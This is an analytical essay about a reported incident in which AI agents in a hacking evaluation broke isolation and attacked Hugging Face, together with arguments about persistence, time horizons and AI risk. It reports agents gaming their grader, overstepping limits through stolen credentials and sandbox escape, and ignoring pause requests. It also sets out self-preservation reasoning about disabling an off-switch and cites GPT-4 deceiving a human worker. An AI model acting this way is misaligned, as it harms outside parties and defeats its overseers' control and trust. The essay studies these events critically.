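Newport explains the hacking without assuming that the models are stupid. He points to several highly capable AI systems that have never gone rogue: Tesla's driving software, the protein-structure program AlphaFold, and Cicero, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy. He thinks the hacking agents differ from these systems because a language model writes their plans, and those plans are plausible but may still violate norms.

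Newport gives the example of a junior engineer who is asked to break into a test server. The engineer would never steal the answers instead, because the task is obviously meant to test the server's security. But a language model may have read many riddles in which the right answer is to do something unexpected, so stealing the answers could look like a good continuation. Newport compares running such agents unsupervised to strapping a weed trimmer to a dog and hoping it clears the garden.

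His account helps explain why the agents' behaviour depended so much on the text they read. After an agent read that hundreds of others were attacking Hugging Face, joining them was a natural next step in the story. The account also fits OpenAI's later tests. In the same kind of evaluation, using ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions could reduce the rate at which a model compromised infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

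However, Newport's account does not explain why so many agents went ahead with the attack. An agent that had just written that the attack was unauthorised could plausibly have refused or tried to report it. Training offers a more specific explanation. OpenAI found that training reinforced attempts to search for hidden files and grading code, which became more common during a run that contributed to the main model. It also suspects that the agents learned to seek each other out because it had trained models to share work on some tasks. OpenAI has not tested these explanations by training a similar model without those rewards, but they would explain why the agents acted this way rather than in another plausible way.

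Newport's comparison with AlphaFold and Cicero is also weak evidence that their way of planning is safer, because neither system has the means to break into a company. AlphaFold can only predict molecular structures, and Cicero can only make moves and send messages in a game. His charge of negligence is better supported. OpenAI admits that it did not run its usual monitoring of models' written reasoning on these tests, and it estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

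### An inflated story?

Critics who think the public heard the wrong story emphasize that negligence. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that journalists and commentators accepted an industry narrative about immensely powerful agents. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, the former OpenAI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf calls talk of the models' autonomy or intent a "convenient framing", because it takes responsibility away from the company while advertising its products. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* similarly criticizes Dwarkesh Patel's description of three "secret AI civilizations".

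Calling the agents a "civilization" overstates what happened. Nearly all of them were copies of one model working on similar tasks, which probably helped them understand each other's cryptic messages immediately. They also overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. Wijk and colleagues warn that their AI-written summaries may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were.

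Higgins errs in the opposite direction by saying that the agents coordinated "as they were instructed to do". Both August accounts contradict this, since OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated. Higgins also rejects the word "hacking", arguing that OpenAI had not restricted the agents properly. But the agents used other people's credentials and previously unknown security flaws to copy private data, which is hacking even if the restrictions were inadequate. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, first disclosed the attack, on July 16, five days before OpenAI said that its models were responsible.

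Higgins also objects that OpenAI kept its safeguards outside the scope of the independent inquiry. This is a good reason to withhold judgement about the safeguards, but it casts little doubt on what the agents wrote and did.

### A loss of control?

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", evidence that agents can now take dangerous actions without human direction. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, agrees that it was a major one. This reading accounts for several facts that the others omit or play down. The agents got past the barriers meant to isolate them and formed a group that no person directed. None of them told a human, and OpenAI learned of their part in the attack on Hugging Face more than a week after it began.

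These events don't show that the agents were trying to escape human control. The investigators found that agents often reasoned about getting past automated security checks, but found only rare and weak signs that they tried to hide from people. When Hugging Face cut off access, one agent mistook this for an overloaded service and decided to wait for it to recover. Humans lost control of the agents for several days, but there was little sign that the agents tried to prolong this. The inquiry did not cover their later attack on OpenAI's own systems, where their behavior may have been different.

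Loss of control is also compatible with much of what Higgins and Khlaaf say. A company can lose control of a system through its own carelessness, as the dog owner in Newport's example would.

### What does it mean to say that the agents "wanted" a score?

These disputes are partly about words such as "wanted" and "believed". The philosopher Daniel Dennett described a way of using them in the early 1970s and developed it in *The Intentional Stance* (1987). He distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics. In the design stance, the observer assumes that the thing will work as its makers intended, which is how most people predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicts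 that it will do whatever would serve those desires if the beliefs were true.

A chess program is the standard example. Hardly anyone could predict its moves by following the electricity through its circuits, but a good player can often predict them by assuming it wants to win and knows the rules. The same approach works for a thermostat, which "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer, but this adds nothing to a simple description of how the thermostat works.

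Attributing beliefs and desires to OpenAI's agents helps explain a good deal of what they did. Knowing only that they predict tokens would not lead anyone to expect an attack on Hugging Face. The agents kept working after they had the flags, looked for information about the grader, and tried to disguise how they had got their answers. An observer would expect this if they wanted a passing score and believed the grader would check their methods. If they had wanted only the answers, they should have stopped once they had the flags. Some agents also gave up their own chance of passing to help others, so an observer has to add a desire to help the group.

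The claim that the agents wanted a score is therefore testable. It implies, for instance, that if the agents had known the grader checked only the flag, most would have submitted it and left Hugging Face alone. Researchers could check this by rerunning the evaluation with that information in the instructions.

The claim does not imply that the agents felt anything, that they hated Hugging Face, or that they had an ambition that would outlast their runs. One wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board, but a model trained on human writing could produce those words without any excitement.

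Predicting the agents' behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to them doesn't settle whether they really have any. Dennett held that a system really has beliefs and desires if this strategy predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. Searle would have denied that a system could have them merely by running a program, and Block's look-up table suggests that behaviour alone cannot be enough. People on both sides can still agree about what the agents were likely to do next.

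Khlaaf's worry about responsibility is important, but saying that the agents "wanted" something need not excuse anyone. If a dog jumps a fence because it wants to chase a cat, its owner still has to pay for the damage. Similarly, OpenAI chose the test, the safeguards and the monitoring, however its agents are best described.

The intentional stance works less well where the agents were inconsistent. It is hard to find a sensible set of beliefs and desires that would lead an agent to help steal private data and then veto a polite email as unethical. The design stance is more useful in such cases because it focuses on what OpenAI's training had rewarded.

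## How do persistence and tools increase what a system can do?

Marcus attributed the growing power of AI agents to loops that make them try again until they get something right. Trying again can turn an unreliable model into an effective system. A harness can also let a model check its work, keep notes, share a job with other agents and calculate exactly, all without changing its weights.

### Trying again and checking

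Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. Its chance of failing *n* independent attempts in a row is 0.98^*n*, so its chance of succeeding at least once is:

1 − 0.98^*n*

This comes to 64% for 50 attempts and 87% for 100. With such a low chance of success on each attempt, most people would give up long before the hundredth, but an agent can continue for as long as its harness runs and someone pays for the computing.

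In a long job, one bad step can spoil everything after it. If a job has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it will complete the job only 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). Suppose the agent can check each step, perhaps by running a test after every change to a program, and can try each step up to three times. It then fails a step only if all three attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.1^3 = 0.001, so it completes the job 98% of the time (0.999^20 ≈ 0.98).

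The extra attempts add little work, since the agent needs only about 22 attempts on average to get through 20 steps. Repeating the entire job is much less effective. If the agent tried all 20 steps up to three times, checking only at the end of each try, it would succeed 32% of the time.

### Notes, extra agents and exact calculation

An agent that keeps no record of its failures may repeat them. If 50 approaches to a problem look equally promising and only one works, an agent that picks an approach at random each time and forgets it afterward has a 64% chance of finding the right one in 50 attempts. An agent that crosses off its failures is certain to find it in that many.

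The harness must keep these notes because the model retains nothing between calls. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, warn that an agent can lose or reverse an earlier decision if the harness leaves it out of the context. What the harness keeps can greatly affect performance. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in one harness and 99.9% in another that preserved its reasoning.

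Sharing a job among agents mainly saves time. If a job takes one agent 100 hours and 90 of those hours can be divided among agents, 30 agents could finish it in 10 + 90/30 = 13 hours. No number of agents could finish it in less than 10 hours. Coordination also takes effort, and OpenAI's agents sometimes overwrote each other's work in July.

Outside programs can prevent the errors that build up in a long calculation. A model that performs 1,000 steps of arithmetic, each with 99.9% reliability, will get the answer right only about 37% of the time. If it writes a short program instead, the computer will carry out all 1,000 steps correctly. But the model still has to choose the right calculation. In the problem about Oliver's kiwis, a model that decided to subtract the five small ones would still get the wrong answer, 185, with a calculator.

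### When trying again doesn't help

The 87% figure depends on the attempts being independent. If a model instead always solves the same 2% of problems and never solves the rest, its success rate is 2% after one attempt and still 2% after 100.

Real models fall between these extremes. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had a model try to fix faults in real software projects. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. If every attempt had an independent 15.9% chance of success, ten attempts at each fault would have fixed 82%. The model must have had a good chance with some faults and almost none with others. Running many copies of the model doesn't solve this problem, because they all have the same weaknesses.

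An agent also has to recognise success. Suppose its check accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. With a 2% success rate, 100 attempts would produce on average two right answers and about five wrong ones that pass. If the agent stops at the first answer that passes, that answer will be right only 29% of the time, however many attempts are allowed. Brown and colleagues found a similar limit in mathematics. With 10,000 attempts, their models produced at least one right answer to more than 95% of the problems. But common ways of picking the right answer, such as choosing the most frequent one, stopped improving after a few hundred attempts.

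Mistakes must also be reversible. If each failed attempt has a 1% chance of doing permanent damage, such as deleting the only copy of some data, the chance of success within 100 attempts falls from 87% to 64%, and the chance of damage is 31%. Software developers can often avoid this by letting an agent work on a copy, but a surgeon or a negotiator usually can't start again from the same position.

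### Time horizons

The usual measure of how long a job an agent can complete is its time horizon, which METR introduced in 2025. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, most of them in software, and records how long they take. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR then runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as:

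P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter. For example, if *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1, the model will succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take people four hours. The horizon is measured in the time a person would need, and the agent may finish much faster.

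*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It attributed the growth mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Reliability and recovery from mistakes matter so much partly because the risk of failure accumulates with each step of a long task. An agent that makes a fatal mistake in 1% of steps has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps. Reducing the rate to 0.1% extends this to about 693 steps. An agent that still makes mistakes in 1% of steps, but notices each one and gets a second, independent attempt, has the same chance of completing about 6,900.

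Progress has since sped up. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026, but *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test had few very long tasks. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error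 in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

Horizons also give little information about work that is hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving at hard-to-score work too, but an agent can't easily reach a good design by retrying if it can't tell which of its designs is good.

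Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between tests and real work is enormous. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reported for work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation may account for part of that difference, because Naam estimated the METR figures from the models' scores on another index. But a large gap would not be surprising, since work inside a company often lacks the clear instructions and automatic checks of a test.

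### Sixty hours on HAWK

Cryptography gives an example of these mechanisms working together. HAWK was a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm that a message or website is genuine. Its designers meant it to resist attack by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview found a serious weakness in HAWK in about 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000.

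Several Mythos agents worked together, with access to published research and two tools for mathematical computing, Python and Sage. Two of them investigated the idea that eventually worked. One wrongly rejected it as infeasible, but the other found a way to use it, and after exchanging messages they agreed it was sound. A single agent might have abandoned the idea after rejecting it. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas.

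The estimated work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK fell from 2^64 operations to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but their keys would have to be twice as long to provide the intended security. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so no one's data was at risk. Wetmore (2026), in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, reports that HAWK's designers withdrew it.

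The work met all the conditions for useful persistence. A failed idea did no harm, different agents judged the same idea differently, and Mythos could run the finished attack to see whether it worked. We can't tell from this case how much each mechanism contributed, because Mythos had all of them.

A second result was harder to check. In about a week, Mythos improved the best known attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. Running the full attack would be impractical, so people had to check the reasoning, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. Anthropic expects such checking to become a bottleneck as models produce more research.

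### Persistence in cyberattacks

In security tests, AI models got further when they had a larger computing budget. For *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026), AISI tested seven models on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company network. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off, though each further gain of the same size required about ten times as many tokens. Better models made a bigger difference. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o averaged 1.7 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, released about 18 months later, averaged 9.8.

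Outside the laboratory, attackers have also begun to benefit from persistence. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports a November 24 warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Since September, the agency had seen a marked rise in attacks that combined automated hacking software with cheap AI models. These attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than attacks made without such tools. The software searched exhaustively and adjusted quickly after failures. But the agency said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that ordinary good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

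Attackers are unusually well placed to benefit from repeated attempts. They can usually tell when they have got in, and others bear the damage they do. They can also try many organisations whose defences differ, so one failure does not make the next much more likely. If an attack works on 2% of organisations, trying it on 100 gives an 87% chance of getting into at least one. But repeated attempts are noisy, which makes the attacks easier to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be quieter.

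A week later the agency was more worried about the strongest models. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two models had solved the hardest simulated network AISI had built, even though AISI had not planted a flaw in it for them to find. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". This is compatible with the November warning, which was about what criminals were doing with cheap models, because the December statement was about what the best models could do in a test. Persistence had made familiar attacks cheaper, but better models may also let attackers carry out unfamiliar ones.

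### Training models to persist

A loop lets a model try again, but the model may still give up. In Anthropic's work on AES, Claude gave up at first, repeatedly concluding that there was nothing to find in such a well-studied cipher. A researcher told it that models "tend to think it is impossible to solve", and later stopped it from switching to an easier target. The researcher offered encouragement but no ideas, and Claude went on to produce about a billion tokens of work.

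Developers would rather not have to encourage models, so they train them to keep going. *Who Taught the Models to Do That?* (Breunig, 2026) collects evidence of this from the companies' own documents. An OpenAI job advertisement describes a team that trains "persistent, proactive intelligence" that can operate computers and collaborate with other agents. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it highlighted that it had trained the model to continue long tasks after older parts of the record had been summarised. Anthropic promoted Claude 4's persistence on long tasks the same year. Both companies have also promoted their models' ability to divide work among several agents.

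OpenAI described the drawback of persistence a few days after the attack on Hugging Face, before it knew the full story. OpenAI said its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but a new model "often kept trying, including by looking for ways to act outside its sandbox", a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems.

An agent that keeps retrying an impossible task will never solve it honestly, but it can become more likely to cheat. If each attempt has a 1% chance of finding an illegitimate route that the agent will take, the chance that it takes one within 300 attempts is about 95%. A persistent agent therefore also needs to be able to tell when to stop. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 for this with impossible programming tasks, where the right response was to recognise the impossibility and give up. The company also changed its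 training to discourage cheating.

Breunig concludes that the attack on Hugging Face is less mysterious than reporters made it seem, because the agents combined abilities that their developers had deliberately given them. This persuasively explains where the abilities came from, and it places responsibility on the developers, as Khlaaf wanted. But Breunig's claim that the software followed instructions, like Woodward's similar remark, leaves out the condition that the agents knowingly broke. Training for persistence explains why they kept going but not why they ignored the limits.

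### Does the ability belong to the model or to the whole system?

People depend on outside help in intellectual work. Few mathematicians could manage without paper, and an astronomer without instruments would know little about distant stars. So an agent that needs a calculator, a file of notes and a hundred attempts may still be intelligent, even though much of its success comes from outside the model.

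Clark and Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that such aids can be part of a person's mind. They imagined two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers said the same of Otto, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They argued more generally that if we would count a process as thinking when it happened inside the head, we should also count it when part of it happens outside.

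Clark and Chalmers thought that only some of the things a person uses become part of the mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what he finds there. He also accepted the entries when he wrote them, though Clark and Chalmers were less sure that this was necessary. By these standards, an agent's own file of notes is a good candidate if the harness always makes it available and the model relies on it. A search engine is a weaker candidate, since a sensible agent will doubt much of what it finds.

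The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that something can help a person think without being part of the thinking. The marks in Otto's notebook mean nothing until he reads them, so they could be an aid to his memory rather than a piece of it. Otto would also still be a person with plans and experiences without his notebook, whereas a model without a harness does nothing between calls. Perrier and Bennett conclude from this dependence, and from how easily small changes in wording alter a model's output, that agents built from a model and a harness lack the stable identity of a normal agent. This may be a reason to doubt that an agent is much like a person, but not to deny what the combined system can do.

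Researchers can measure ability without settling where a mind ends. They can test different models in the same harness to isolate the model's contribution, or vary the harness around one model to isolate the harness's. To compare a model with a person, they can give both the same tools, as when PaperQA2 competed with specialists who could use the whole internet.

Credit for an improvement can't always be divided clearly between a model and its harness. The people who devised the Schema harness deserve part of the credit for its scores on ARC-AGI-3. But when a model builds the harness, the improvement is partly the model's own work. During the work on AES, Claude rewrote its own harness after the researcher's first message, adding instructions to look for new ideas.

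## Must a system think like a person to be dangerous?

An agent can do damage whether its abilities come from its model, its harness or a file of notes. It is less clear whether it could do serious damage without something like a person's understanding and motives. Several writers since 1960 have argued that limited intelligence doesn't make a system harmless. By their reasoning, OpenAI's agents could pose a significant threat even if they were "not actually that smart", as Marcus put it.

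### The purpose put into the machine

The warning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), rests partly on a program that played draughts. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it, although Wiener still rated the human brain far above any machine in the higher areas of logic. A machine can therefore outdo people at a task without being more intelligent. It can also work so fast that people understand what it has done only when it is too late to intervene.

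Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. It might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory could do this without ill will and with hardly any intelligence. The owner can switch it off at any time, but that doesn't help if he doesn't know he needs to. Wiener advised people to check that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want.

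Daniel Dennett called the ability to do something well without understanding it "competence without comprehension". A newly hatched cuckoo, still blind, pushes the other eggs out of the nest, and the host birds then feed only the cuckoo. Natural selection gave the chick this deadly behaviour, but the chick doesn't understand its purpose. But this is only one behaviour, so it doesn't show that a system could do many different things well without comprehension. Evidence from inside neural networks suggests that broad competence brings some understanding, though often less than a person would have.

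In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. He warns that a machine with the wrong objective will do more harm if it is good at achieving it. His example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Software designed to maximise clicks can show people what they already like, but it can also change what they like. People with extreme political views click more predictably, so the software may learn to make users more extreme. Russell blames such software for the resurgence of fascism, a much-disputed claim, but software could make users more extreme in this way without having political opinions or, as he says, much intelligence.

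### Why intelligence does not settle a system's goals

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that a more capable machine need not have better goals. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By "intelligence" Bostrom meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which can serve any goal. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell gives the example that making a self-driving car a better driver will not cause it to start refusing addresses divisible by 17.

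Bostrom allowed some exceptions to his thesis. A very simple system could not hold a very complex goal, and a mind that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns what is possible, not what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people often replace this modest claim with a stronger one, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. The objection is fair, because developers train language models on human writing and then on human preferences rather than picking them at random from all possible minds. The resulting models are unlikely to care only about counting grains of sand.

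Experiments are needed to measure how often capable systems behave badly. In simulated security challenges, Claude Mythos 5 often attacked outsiders, while the later Opus 5.5 never did. Both are highly capable, so ability alone did not determine how they behaved.

### Subgoals that serve almost any goal

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will often have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. An AI whose only final goal is to calculate the digits of pi will calculate more of them if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, reasons better, and has better technology and more computers and energy. The same would be true if its goal were to make paperclips.

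Even a modest goal may not limit an AI's pursuit of resources. An AI that had to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep checking that it had made 32, and acquire more equipment to check again. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the AI would continue as long as checking had no downside and no other action served its goal better.

An agent can act to preserve itself without any fear of death. Suppose it is certain to finish its task unless someone switches it off, and there is a 10% chance that someone will. It will succeed 90% of the time. If it can disable the switch with only a 1% risk of ruining the task, doing so raises its chance of success to 99%, so an agent that cares only about finishing will disable the switch. But if there is a 15% risk that people will notice the attempt and stop the agent, its chance of success falls to 85%, and it will do better to leave the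 switch alone.

An agent may or may not conclude that it should preserve itself, depending on its circumstances. Bostrom said that resources, too, may not be worth pursuing when they are hard to obtain or when rivals of similar strength already hold them.

Together, these ideas form an argument with three premises:

1. Machines can become very effective at achieving goals. "Intelligence" here means effectiveness, as in Legg and Hutter's definition.
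2. Effectiveness does not ensure that a machine has goals people would want it to have. "Intelligence" has the same meaning here, and does not include wisdom or moral insight.
3. Many different goals give a machine reason to keep running, protect its goal and gain resources, which can bring it into conflict with people. The machine needs enough intelligence to see that these steps would help.

None of the premises involves feelings, consciousness or human-like thinking, so the conclusion is that a machine could be dangerous without them. How dangerous it would be depends on how effective it is and how well people can stop it.

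### Are people projecting their own motives?

Some critics think these supposed subgoals are human motives wrongly attributed to machines. The psychologist Steven Pinker says that AI horror stories "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Yann LeCun argues that AI will not have an instinct for self-preservation unless people build one in. Russell replies that nobody has to, because "it’s hard to achieve objectives if you’re dead", which gives a machine with almost any objective a reason to preserve itself.

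Bostrom shared some of the critics' concern and thought it unhelpful to call the subgoals "drives", since the word suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. Most people file their tax returns to save themselves trouble, and we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. Pinker and LeCun are right that intelligence does not bring a lust for power, but a machine could still seek power because it is useful for achieving other goals.

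The critics are more convincing when they say that people exaggerate the evidence. In a well-known test, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. When a worker hired online asked whether it was a robot, it answered that it had a vision impairment. If Anyone Builds It's *Aren’t AIs just tools?* cites the episode as a sign that language models already take initiative. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) calls the popular version "wildly misleading" and argues that such stories reveal more about people than about language models. The researchers gave GPT-4 a lot of help, so the episode is weak evidence of initiative. It is better evidence of an ability to deceive, since GPT-4 reasoned in writing that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse.

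The July incident offers better evidence about subgoals, but that evidence is mixed. Among the agents whose reasoning investigators classified, about two-thirds joined the attack partly to get infrastructure or credentials for wider use. Their assigned task was to pass a test, yet they pursued resources, as Bostrom predicted. But the investigators found little sign that agents tried to hide from people or prolong their freedom, and some gave up their own chance of passing to help others.

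### Does the argument change the meaning of "intelligence"?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, criticise a stronger argument, that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's survival. They reduce it to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

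They argue that to escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence, including the ability to step back from a task and consider what else matters. But intelligence is compatible with any goal only if it is instrumental, meaning the ability to find good means to a given end. If the premises use "intelligence" in these two different senses, the conclusion does not follow.

Müller and Cannon's main example is a greatly improved Go program. People who worry about AI imagine it realising that it could win by bribing its opponent, or that it cannot win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a program able to think so far beyond the board would never recognise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They compare a purely instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who carries out orders, and a general intelligence to a commander who has to keep reconsidering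 what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

The comparison with an army is weak support for Müller and Cannon's argument, because a commander who gives up a battle has changed an intermediate goal but still wants to win the war. Their example of an adult who lets a child win at chess supports them better, because the adult puts the child's enjoyment above victory. But the adult presumably cared about the child before the game, and did not come to care by being good at chess.

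The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. A superintelligent AI could think about whether its goal was good, but it would need a standard to judge by, and that standard would be its current goal. Suppose an AI cares only about paperclips, and expects to make a billion of them if it keeps this goal but none if it devotes itself to preserving ecosystems instead. It will keep its goal. It would switch only in special cases, such as when a more powerful AI promised it a huge number of paperclips for switching and threatened to destroy every paperclip if it refused.

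Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a thought from concluding that it is true. An intelligent agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence stops it from believing that it is. If "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", the Go program is right to reject the idea that sparing humanity is better, other things being equal.

Häggström accepts that his reply would fail if three disputed claims were all true: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that an agent that knows them will necessarily act on them. Bostrom thought his own thesis could still hold in that case, because an agent might be superb at planning but lack the faculty needed to discover moral truths. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall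 on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational but could still plan very well.

Häggström makes the better case about what is possible, but his reply assumes an agent with a definite final goal, which doesn't describe current agents well. OpenAI's agents moved from finding a flag to studying a grader, and some went on to help other agents with different tasks. One that had paused over the ethics of the attack resumed when another agent posted "GO". An agent like this might take up or drop a moral consideration depending on what it has just read. Its ability to reflect on goals is therefore a weak safeguard, but the agent is also unlikely to defend one goal as rigidly as the paperclip maker.

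Müller and Cannon concede that AI with only instrumental intelligence could cause very significant damage if people design or use it badly. They say no one has soundly argued that AI poses a risk of extinction, but they do not deny that a machine could be dangerous without thinking like a person.

### Wouldn't a clever machine know what people meant?

Melanie Mitchell has made a similar objection based on common sense. She argues that a machine would have to understand people very well to outwit them, so it would surely also grasp what they meant by their instructions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks likewise thinks a program could not be smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people gave it "without understanding the ways in which it was causing problems for those same humans".

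Russell answers that the machine might understand the problems perfectly well. If its objective leaves out something people value, it will not treat damage to that thing as a problem, even if it knows that people mind. The evidence on task fixation supports him. Once Mythos 5 had the facts, it could usually say that attacking a stranger's project was harmful, but this did not reduce its attacks.

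Mitchell's objection does count against an older picture of the danger. Wiener compared machines to the talisman in "The Monkey's Paw", which grants a father's wish for £200 by having his son killed at work, so that the factory pays the father that sum. Current language models would recognise that the father did not mean this. That ability does not guarantee good behaviour, but it should be easier to train a model to respect a purpose it can already recognise. Later Anthropic models, which attacked much less than Mythos 5, may be an example, although they also suspected more often that they were being tested.

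### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the word "intelligence" hides a more useful distinction between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. A program could be the best military strategist in history and still have no power if nobody connected it to anything or took its advice. As Wladawsky-Berger (2025) summarises their view, people and organisations will keep most of the control, and human work will increasingly consist of working with AI and controlling it.

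Narayanan and Kapoor point to controls that organisations already use on other technologies. Auditors can inspect a system, fail-safes can stop it when something goes wrong, and administrators can give it only the access its job requires, a rule known as least privilege. They also doubt that anyone would put a paperclip maximiser in charge of a factory, because a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch some quickly would fail long before then.

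Narayanan and Kapoor are right to distinguish capability from power, since some arguments infer great influence directly from great intelligence. But on a computer network, an AI system can use its capabilities to gain power without anyone's permission. OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials and software flaws to gain unauthorised access to Hugging Face. The attack also happened during a test, the stage at which Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to catch bad behaviour before it matters.

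The same events support them in other ways. Hugging Face shut the agents out within days, and OpenAI had not been running its usual monitoring. So ordinary controls could have prevented much of the harm, but a leading AI company did not use them, even though it knew it was testing the ability to hack. Institutions can limit the danger only as far as they apply the controls they have, and companies racing to release models may be tempted to skip them.

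### Which dangers need which abilities

Much of the dispute comes from treating "dangerous" as a single property. Accidents, deliberate misuse and sustained resistance to human control require different abilities:

| Ability | Accident by a fixated agent | Misuse by people | Sustained action against human opposition | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Makes harm more likely | Helpful | Essential | Strong: agents work for days |
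| Tool use | Essential | Usually essential | Essential | Strong |
| Planning | A little is enough | People can supply it | Essential, perhaps over months | Strong for tasks with checkable results, weaker for open-ended work |
| Adaptation to opponents | Unnecessary | People can supply it | Essential | Partial: shown in games and short attacks |
| Model of other minds | Unnecessary | Helpful for fraud | Essential, at least for predicting people | Mixed: models can deceive people, but their understanding is uneven |

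Accidents require less ability than other kinds of harm. The coding assistant that deleted a developer's test file needed only permission to delete files and a goal that left out the purpose of the tests. A single bad step can cause an accident, although an agent that keeps trying has more chances to take one. Every ability needed for a serious accident already exists, so the severity depends mostly on what an agent can access and whether anyone can undo what it does.

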